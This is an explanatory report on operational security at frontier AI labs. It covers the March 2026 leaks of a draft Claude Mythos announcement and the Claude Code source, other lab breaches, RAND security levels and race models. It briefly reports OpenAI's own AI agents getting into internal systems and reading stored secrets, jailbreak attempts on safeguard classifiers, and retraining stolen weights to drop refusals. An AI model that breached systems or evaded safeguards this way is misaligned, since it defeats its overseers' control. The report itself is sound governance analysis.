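# Operational security at frontier AI labs: why leaks of model plans and source code matter for safety governance

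## What an AI lab has to keep secret, and from whom

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They hold a good deal of information that outsiders should not have. Operational security means the everyday practices that protect this information, such as controlling who can open which file, what a website makes public by default, and what goes into a software release. These practices can fail even when nobody attacks the lab. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of an unreleased model and, days later, the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code.

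Neither disclosure gave outsiders a model, so it is not obvious why either matters for AI safety and not just for Anthropic's business. That depends on what outsiders can do with each thing a lab keeps secret, and on who those outsiders are.

### What there is to protect

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, focuses on this one asset because the weights are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To reproduce such a model, a rival would need that money, along with the data and the know-how. A thief with the weights needs only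 the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These 2024 prices are out of date, but running a model still costs a tiny fraction of what training one does.

One kind of source code is product code, the software that customers use. In a tool like Claude Code, much of it is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits so that it can work as an agent. The harness leaked in March but the weights did not, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. A competitor can read product code to learn how the tool works and improve its own, and an attacker can search it for weak points. Neither can run the model from it, because the harness only sends requests to a model that stays on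 the lab's servers.

Training code prepares the data, trains the model and tests the result. Someone with chips, data and engineers could use it to train their own model. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell what it said was this kind of code, stolen from the French lab Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes the haul as 450 code repositories totaling about five gigabytes, including code for training, fine-tuning and benchmarking. Mistral replied that the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and its advisory (Mistral, 2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no impact on its wider infrastructure. The hackers asked for no more than $25,000, which fits Mistral's account better than theirs, though they may have set a low price to sell quickly.

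Labs also have to protect the ideas that their training code implements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights let the holder use one model, while a stolen insight can help the holder build several generations of models, but only if they also have the computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. Insights are also harder to protect because people share them in documents and conversations and remember them, so securing the code is not enough. Leaked product code such as a harness may also contain insights, because the report counts harness techniques among them.

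Launch plans are the least important of the four assets. They include the name, timing, price and expected abilities of an unannounced model. A rival can use them to decide when to release its own model, and a journalist can publish them. But nobody can use them to run or build a model, and they lose most of their value on launch day.

### How secrets get out

Here, a leak is a disclosure that an organisation accidentally causes. The draft announcement is an example. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private, and nobody had marked the draft private.

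In May 2026, attackers breached OpenAI by slipping malware into TanStack, a free software package that many developers use. The malware reached two employees' devices, and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from the code repositories those employees could open. The same attack also affected Mistral. In an earlier breach, in 2023, an intruder stole details of the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where staff discussed it. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder is not thought to have obtained training data or algorithms, and that the company kept quiet about the incident.

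An insider who steals from a lab already has permission to be there. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account while in talks with one Chinese technology company and setting up another. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages dealt with Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. By that account, the theft involved the means of making models, not the weights of any model.

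A customer, or someone posing as one, can misuse a model without breaking in, by sending it requests and using the answers in ways the lab forbids. The important case here is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US security agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation deprives the lab of part of what made the weights valuable, even though no file leaves the lab, so "model theft" below covers both copying the weights and distilling the model.

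Anthropic relied on these distinctions in March, when its spokesperson told Nolan that the code leak was "human error, not a security breach". That is correct on the definitions above, but they only distinguish leaks from breaches by cause. Whatever the cause, a hostile intelligence service can download a public file as easily as a hobbyist can. The intruder in a breach can now also be an AI system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents got into the company's internal systems in 2026 and were able to read 956 stored secrets.

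### Who might come for them

Whether a lab's defences are good enough depends on the attacker, who could be anyone from a student to a state agency with a billion dollars. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the corresponding grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply both scales to algorithmic insights.

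| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Who this includes | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
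| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets understate what states can do because they cover one operation and leave out the infrastructure that an intelligence agency has already built and can reuse. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

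Insiders fit the scale awkwardly, since a disgruntled researcher has a badge and a password but nothing like ten colleagues and a million dollars. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, even though the measures differ. A lab at SL2 may therefore follow industry best practice throughout and still have no adequate defense against an employee like Ding. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

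The defences become much more demanding from SL1 to SL5. At SL1, a lab uses reputable cloud providers, multifactor authentication and access controls. SL2 adds measures such as keeping weights only on servers, guarding the data centres and paying for outside security reviews. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the lab runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL4 requires isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief could not quickly remove a file of several terabytes. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and eight independent layers of security compared with two at SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. It defines SL1 to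 SL4 systems as ones that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and the labs, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is still useful as a common vocabulary, because "secure against OC3" is specific enough to debate, unlike "secure" alone. But meeting every SL4 measure does not show that a lab can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

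Attackers need little skill to obtain leaked material. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated misconfigured systems and exposed credentials as exploitable even by attackers at OC1, because the defender has already made the mistake. Skill matters more when an attacker tries to use the leaked material.

### Why security belongs to safety governance

Safety governance is the set of company policies, laws and outside checks intended to keep dangerous AI systems from causing harm. Much of it currently consists of controls on how people access a model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current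 pair also shares one model and differs in safeguards and vetting.

The main safeguards are classifiers, AI systems separate from the model that watch for requests about topics such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology. When a classifier in Fable 5 detected such a request, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. It worked hard to make the classifiers difficult to evade. Testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat the classifiers on all types of requests, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

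These safeguards apply only to people who use the model through Anthropic. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers or vetting, and Anthropic would have no log of their requests. The model would still tend to refuse harmful requests, but they could retrain it to comply. The lab also couldn't undo the loss. Anthropic once suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it, but a lab can cut off access this way only while it controls every copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

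Distillation gets around the same controls less completely, because the copy acquires only some of the original's abilities. The copy's owner decides what safeguards to add, if any. Anthropic gives this as a reason for having Fable 5's classifiers detect distillation as well as dangerous questions.

Limiting the release of a dangerous model works only if the lab can prevent the model from being stolen or leaked. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that guarding particular copies then has no further value, and the safety question becomes whether to publish at all. Anthropic will not offer a model with Mythos's hacking abilities to the public without safeguards, and that restriction depends almost entirely on keeping the model secure.

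This is reason enough to keep weights secret, but it doesn't show whether a lab has to keep anything else secret. The March 2026 leaks contained no weights, so nobody could have used them to get a model without its safeguards. If the leaks matter for safety, the effect must be less direct, and there are three claims about how it works.

One claim is that leaks change how labs compete, because a rival that learns of a coming model or studies a leaked harness may hurry its own release and test it less. A second is that leaked code or documents make a later attack easier, perhaps by showing an attacker how a lab's internal systems fit together. A third is that a leak is a reason to trust the lab less even if nobody uses the material, because the company that left a draft announcement in public view is also asking governments and the public to believe it can keep its weights from spies. One of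 these claims can be true of a leak when another isn't. A leak might be worthless to a thief and still be a fair reason to doubt the lab, or it might help a rival a great deal while revealing nothing about how well the lab guards its weights.

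## What was disclosed in March 2026, and how

Whether any of these claims holds for the March 2026 leaks depends on what Anthropic exposed, for how long, and through what mistake. The leaks came five days apart. Anthropic exposed the draft announcement through the system behind its website, and it accidentally included the source code in a routine update of Claude Code.

### The draft announcement

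Anthropic stores its web pages in a content management system (CMS), a program that holds a website's text and images, including files that haven't been published. Anthropic's CMS required no login, so anyone who knew how to phrase the request could list and download the files, including unpublished ones. Nolan reported that Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the material for Fortune, counted close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog.

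*How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a technical reconstruction on iter.ca, adds detail about why the files were public by default. The CMS was Sanity, a commercial product that by default lets anyone read whatever a customer has marked as published. Some websites need this because the visitor's browser fetches content directly from the CMS. Anthropic's website doesn't work that way, so the company could have turned off public access without affecting the site, but it hadn't. The reconstruction suggests that someone at Anthropic marked the announcement as published in the CMS before the website had a page to show it on. In both this account and Nolan's, secrecy depended on a person remembering to change a setting.

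Anthropic created and last edited the draft on March 13. Fortune alerted the company on March 26, and Anthropic restricted access before the story ran that evening. But Sanity keeps old versions of documents, by default for a year on its enterprise plans, and anyone who could read a document could also read its history. The iter.ca post's author used this history to retrieve the announcement after Anthropic had deleted it, then emailed the company at 10 p.m. Anthropic replied nine minutes later and by morning required a login for all access. The draft was open to the public for up to two weeks. It is unclear how many people found it, but at least one saved a copy and put it online.

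Most of the files were trivial, such as banners, logos and unused images from old blog posts, but the draft was important. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, the draft named the model Claude Mythos and introduced a new tier called Capybara, which would be larger and more expensive than Opus, until then the top of Anthropic's range. Nolan gives no price. Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which scored far above Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

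The draft was most explicit about hacking. Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Much of the draft covered how Anthropic intended to release a dangerous model safely, including by giving organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software first.

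A few other files were sensitive for more ordinary reasons. One, a PDF, described a two-day retreat for the heads of large European companies at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend, and the guests would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. The PDF did not name the other guests. The title of one image referred to an employee's parental leave.

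Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It said that its AI tools played no part, and that the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Nothing in Nolan's description of the files contradicts this. The company also called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication", although the announcement already had headings and a publication date.

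### The source code of Claude Code

On March 31, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public registry from which developers install JavaScript software. The article *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to March 30, perhaps because of time zones. The package contained a 59.8-megabyte file that Anthropic used for internal debugging. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, announced the find on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, according to VentureBeat (2026). The Hacker News reports that the post has had more than 28.8 million views.

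The file was a source map, which matches each position in a program's released code to a line in the original. Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, using descriptive names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a tool called a bundler merges the files, strips out the comments and shortens the names. The result runs normally but is hard for people to read, so programmers use the source map to trace a crash to the right line of the original code.

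A source map can also include a field called sourcesContent, which holds the full text of every original file. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on preventing such accidents, explains that a map with this field filled in is a complete copy of the program. Without the field, the leak is minor, because the map only relates positions in one file to positions in another.

Reports disagreed about whether the source map Anthropic published contained the code or only pointed to it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* gives the same account. Xie and Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026) both place the code in the map itself. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire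 Source* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the map contained the code and also referred to an archive.

The map did contain the code. A page on the code-hosting site cnb.cool shows how to rebuild the files from the npm package alone, without an archive. It lists 4,756 files, of which 2,850 are third-party software that Claude Code relies on and 1,906 are Anthropic's own. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) also reports 1,906 proprietary files, which matches the widely reported figure of about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files.

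VentureBeat and Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026) both mention that Shou's post also linked to an archive, which may explain some of the confusion. The reports don't establish who put the archive there, but this matters little because everyone who installed the update already had the code.

The harness code included about 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, and a component of roughly 46,000 lines that manages calls to the model, according to InfoQ. One module could insert fake tool definitions into requests to spoil the data of anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model. Another, called Undercover Mode, instructed the model not to reveal Anthropic's internal information when contributing to public software projects. NodeSource counted 44 switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. One, KAIROS,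 would let Claude Code keep running in the background and act without waiting for a request.

The code also revealed some launch plans. VentureBeat found the code names of several models, including Capybara, and internal comments on Capybara's performance. Its eighth version made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. Nolan quotes nothing as unflattering from the draft announcement, which Anthropic had written for customers.

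Anthropic said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Xie reports that the files included the addresses of internal databases, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement because an address is not a password. Some developers argued that the leak revealed little. The compressed version of Claude Code had always been available to anyone who installed it, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the prompts were already readable in that version. The leak added the original names, comments and file structure, which make half a million lines of code much easier to understand.

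### How the source map got into the release

By default, npm publishes every file in a package's folder. To keep a file out, developers must list it in an exclusion file or specify which files to include. They can also run a single command to see what a package contains before they publish it. According to several of the technical accounts, Anthropic's exclusion rules did not cover source maps.

There was less agreement on why the build had produced a source map at all. Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a set of JavaScript tools. Xie and NodeSource partly blame a known bug that made Bun generate source maps even when developers had turned them off. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, rejected this explanation, according to AkitaOnRails (2026). *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* (2026) also quotes Boris Cherny, the head of engineering for Claude Code, as confirming that "it was not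 related to bun". Anthropic has acquired Bun, so neither denial is independent. But Cherny had a reason to blame the bug, because otherwise his own team was at fault.

Cherny said that releasing Claude Code involved "a few manual steps" and that the team had got one wrong. Cherny blamed the process or infrastructure, not any one person, and said the team was adding automation and further checks (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

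Roy Paz, a senior AI security researcher at LayerX Security who had also examined the leaked draft, told Nolan that someone appeared to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. Paz also said that large companies usually require several checks before releasing code, but at Anthropic "a single misconfiguration or misclick" seemed to have been enough to expose everything.

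Anthropic may well be right to deny the shortcut, but its denial makes the complaint about missing checks more convincing. If all the safeguards were in place, they still let through a 60-megabyte file containing the entire program. Cherny's account also supports the complaint, because a process with an effective automatic check would not have depended on one manual step.

Xie suggests that AI-written code was a deeper cause. Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of Cherny's own contributions to the tool, and Xie argues that AI coding tools tend to overlook packaging. They add what a user asks for but rarely exclude a file that nobody mentioned. This is plausible in general, but Xie offers no direct evidence that an AI wrote the faulty settings, and Cherny describes a manual step.

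Xie is more persuasive on how easily Anthropic could have caught the mistake. Xie built a small imitation of the faulty package and ran an automated scanner, which found the embedded source code and blocked the release. Xie designed both the scanner and the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on real software. But even a simple tool can detect a source map in a package.

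### Copies and takedowns

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 and replaced it with one that had no source map, according to heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026). By then, copies were spreading on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hacker News found the code still available in a repository that users had copied, or "forked", 82,000 times.

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright holders ask a website to take down infringing material without first going to court. It named one repository and claimed that most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent. GitHub can disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories when a complainant makes that claim, and in this case it disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

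Some of the affected repositories contained nothing from the leak. PiunikaWeb reports that developers received notices for forking Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, and that one of these forks held only skills, examples and documentation. Cherny said this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. The number in the title is misleading because GitHub had applied a single notice to all 8,100 repositories.

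The takedowns made direct copies harder to find, but they did not affect rewrites. Within hours of the leak, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python as Claw-Code. Claw-Code collected about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online a month later. Jenkins thinks it may count as a derivative of Anthropic's work, which copyright would cover, but no court has tested this. The extent of Anthropic's copyright in the original is also uncertain. According to one report, Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and US law does not protect work that an AI produces without a human author.

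According to Trend Micro, criminals exploited the publicity within 24 hours by setting up fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories that installed password-stealing malware. On the morning of the leak, attackers also compromised axios, a package that Claude Code depends on, and anyone who installed Claude Code through npm during a window of about three hours may have downloaded malware with it. Several reports covered this attack together with the leak, but it was a separate breach.

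### The exposure of February 2025

Anthropic had exposed Claude Code's source once before. Nolan reports that in February 2025 an early version exposed its original code and showed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic removed that version. According to NDTV, the company fixed the problem in 2025, but it returned in version 2.1.88. InfoQ also reports that some 2025 versions contained full source maps.

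The takedowns followed a similar course. In March 2025, Anthropic filed a notice against one repository and claimed that most of its forks also infringed. GitHub then applied the notice to a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). A separate notice, also published by GitHub, covered 15 copies of OpenAGI, a project whose author had extracted code from the official package and removed the login requirement. In that notice, Anthropic stated that its own public repository had contained additional files when first created. Some of the early code may therefore have come from there rather than from a source map.

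Reports differ on how often this has happened. NDTV calls the March 2026 leak the second in a year, while InfoQ calls it "reportedly the third instance". Even two leaks are harder to excuse than one, because by March 2026 Anthropic had known for about a year that a release could expose this product's source code, and its process still relied on someone doing a manual step correctly.

### Accidental disclosures at other developers

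Other companies have made similar mistakes. Nolan reports that in late 2025 Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. In 2018, a public file on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch.

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed much more in 2020, when they posted a link on GitHub to share some image-recognition models. The link opened their entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also let visitors change files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models others were downloading. The link had been public for almost three years when the security company Wiz discovered it in June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days after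 Wiz reported it.

In 2025, an xAI employee published a private key in a GitHub repository. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of Grok. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. Of all these cases, this one came closest to exposing a frontier model. Someone with the key could not have copied the weights, but they could have used the unreleased models and perhaps collected enough answers to distill them.

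Two other leaks mainly affected users. In January 2025, Wiz found that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had left a database on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats and secret keys. The entries went back to January 6, and DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz warned it at the end of the month. In March 2023, a bug in a software library that OpenAI used showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

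These cases can't show whether Anthropic is more careless than its competitors. The public usually learns of a leak because an outsider finds it, and outsiders look harder at some companies than at others. Fortune warned that AI coding tools, including Claude Code, make exposed files easier to find, so a rise in reported leaks might partly be due to better searching.

None of these cases exposed the weights of an unreleased frontier model. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in 2023, but Meta had deliberately shared them with approved researchers, and someone else then made them public. The table below leaves this case out because it was not a leak in the sense used here.

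| Asset | Case | Cause | How long it was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch plans | Anthropic, March 2026: draft on Claude Mythos, among close to 3,000 files | CMS readable without a login | Up to two weeks for the draft |
| Launch plans | Apple, 2018: iPhone names | Names listed in a public website file | Hours before launch |
| Product code and some launch plans | Anthropic, March 2026: Claude Code | Source map in an npm release | Withdrawn within about a day; copies remain |
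| Product code | Anthropic, February 2025: Claude Code | Source map, and possibly files in a public repository | Unclear |
| Product code | Apple, 2025: App Store website | Debugging files left active | Unclear |
| Access to private models | xAI, 2025: key to at least 60 models | Employee published the key on GitHub | About two months |
| Internal files and passwords | Microsoft, 2020–2023: 38 terabytes | Link opened a whole storage account | Almost three years |
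| User data and secret keys | DeepSeek, January 2025: over a million log entries | Database without a password | Unclear; logs began about three weeks before the fix |
| User data | OpenAI, March 2023: chat titles and payment details | Bug in a software library | About nine hours for payment details |

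## How a leaked launch plan can affect competition

The leaked draft announcement of Claude Mythos is a good test of the claim that leaks make labs compete less safely, because rivals learned about an upcoming model but got no code to copy.

### What a rival can learn from a launch plan

A launch plan often covers a model's abilities, timing and price, who will get it first, and why the lab is being careful. Anthropic's draft touched on all five but was vague about timing and price. It had a publication date, but Quartz reports that Anthropic had not scheduled a public launch, so the date was probably only for the announcement.

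| Part of the plan | What the Mythos draft contained | How long a rival can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Much higher scores than Opus 4.6 in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity | Until the lab publishes its own results |
| Timing | Training finished; no date for general release | Until launch |
| Price | Higher than Opus | Until launch |
| First customers | Organisations that could use the model to strengthen their software | Until those customers have committed, perhaps a few weeks |
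| Reasons for caution | Hacking ability far ahead of other models | As long as the lab restricts the model |

Of the details in a leaked launch plan, the reasons for caution stay useful to rivals longest. A rival that knows Anthropic considers a model too dangerous for general sale also knows that Anthropic will be slow to sell it, and can pursue the model's potential customers in the meantime. Anthropic did not offer a model of this class to the general public until June.

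### From a leaked plan to weaker safety

A leaked launch plan can weaken safety by changing how labs compete only if rivals learn something new from it and have time to act on it before the lab announces the model. Their response must also take time away from safety work, and losing that work must make the outcome more dangerous.

Rivals already knew a good deal by March 26. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "high capability" for cybersecurity. The same week, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could find unknown flaws in software already in use. According to Nolan, a small group of customers was testing Mythos before the leak, and some of them may have talked. The day after the leak, the bank Berenberg said the functions under discussion were "not new in principle" (ShareCompare, 2026). Any competitor would have assumed that Anthropic was training something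 better than Opus, but it would have been harder to guess that the training was finished, or that Anthropic thought the new model was far ahead of every other model at hacking.

A leaked launch plan may add little to what labs already announce and tell journalists and customers, but rivals discount marketing and may give more weight to a document they were not supposed to see. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) formalizes the second point. In its model, a lab with evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability decides whether to publish a warning, and a rival that sees the warning decides whether to speed up. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of a lead than the same findings released regardless of the lab's wishes.

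In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs with such evidence have an advanced lead. A rival that sees a voluntary warning puts the chance of such a lead at only 60%, and speeds up 61% of the time. If the evidence came out automatically, the rival would put the chance at 70% and would always speed up.

Although a leak resembles the automatic case, the Mythos draft is a poor example of it. Anthropic had written the draft for publication, so it had apparently already decided to give the warning. Anthropic also had the usual commercial reasons to describe the model favourably. The unflattering comments about Capybara in the Claude Code source are more credible because nobody wrote them for customers.

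Rivals had twelve days between Fortune's report and Anthropic's announcement of the model on April 7. A rival that had found the draft on March 13, the day Anthropic created it, would have had 25 days. Neither period is long enough to plan and train a frontier model, but a lab could move the release date of a nearly finished model, cut short a round of testing, or shift engineers and computing power to another project.

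Labs sometimes redirect research quickly in response to a rumour. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But work on a mathematics problem does not involve the safety tests that precede a product launch, so this is not evidence that OpenAI would skip them.

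A lab in a hurry may cut safety work, even though it could also save time by buying more computing power, dropping a feature or releasing a smaller model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that a company can develop faster by spending less on safety, security and impact evaluation, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their own spending in these areas. In the worst case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth the risk.

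*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The experiment tested whether people responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. A rival could well conclude from Anthropic's draft that it had fallen behind. But the players had no safety team, board or regulator to answer to, so the result probably applies only partly to labs.

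A rival might also slow down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release too early when being first brings an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a competitor's experience. A lab that read about Anthropic's cautious plan could wait for Anthropic to discover the problems first.

### A model of the race

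*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out when competition makes AI development more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

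The winner's level of safety is also its probability of success. If the winner chose 0.8, there is an 80% chance that the AI works as intended and a 20% chance of a disaster that affects everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

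Armstrong and his coauthors then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for a narrow and a wide lead, with an enmity of 0.5.

| | Narrow lead (0.1) | Wide lead (0.4) |
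|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety (lead divided by 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |
| Safety level the second team must go below to win | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second team's payoff if it wins just below that level | About 0.1 | About 0.4 |
| Second team's payoff if it lets the leader win (0.5 times the leader's safety) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The second team's payoff is about the same whether or not it overtakes, so the leader can maintain that level of safety, but no higher, and still win. If the leader with the narrow lead raised its safety to 0.3, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.2. Its payoff would then be about 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it let the leader win, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

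Knowing more about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team usually loses. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes large risks if the second team is close behind.

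In some cases, secrecy raises the risk in the model. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more sharing in some situations and more secrecy in others.

A leaked launch plan makes some of the private information in a race public, and whether this is dangerous depends on the gap it reveals. Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of other models in hacking. Under the race model, a rival that believed this would have had little reason to cut its precautions in that area, because doing so would not have let it catch up. A leak that revealed a narrow lead would be more worrying. The race model does not cover one-sided leaks like this one, in which rivals learned about Anthropic but Anthropic learned nothing about them.

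### What later models change

Armstrong and his coauthors assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing for a dangerous military technology and allows for luck. A number they call decisiveness determines how much a small advantage matters. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting its safety has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, and an 88% chance when it is 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

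Public information has two opposing effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions when they discover they are close. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high, which makes public information the more dangerous option. When decisiveness is low, cutting precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the safer option once decisiveness falls below 6.

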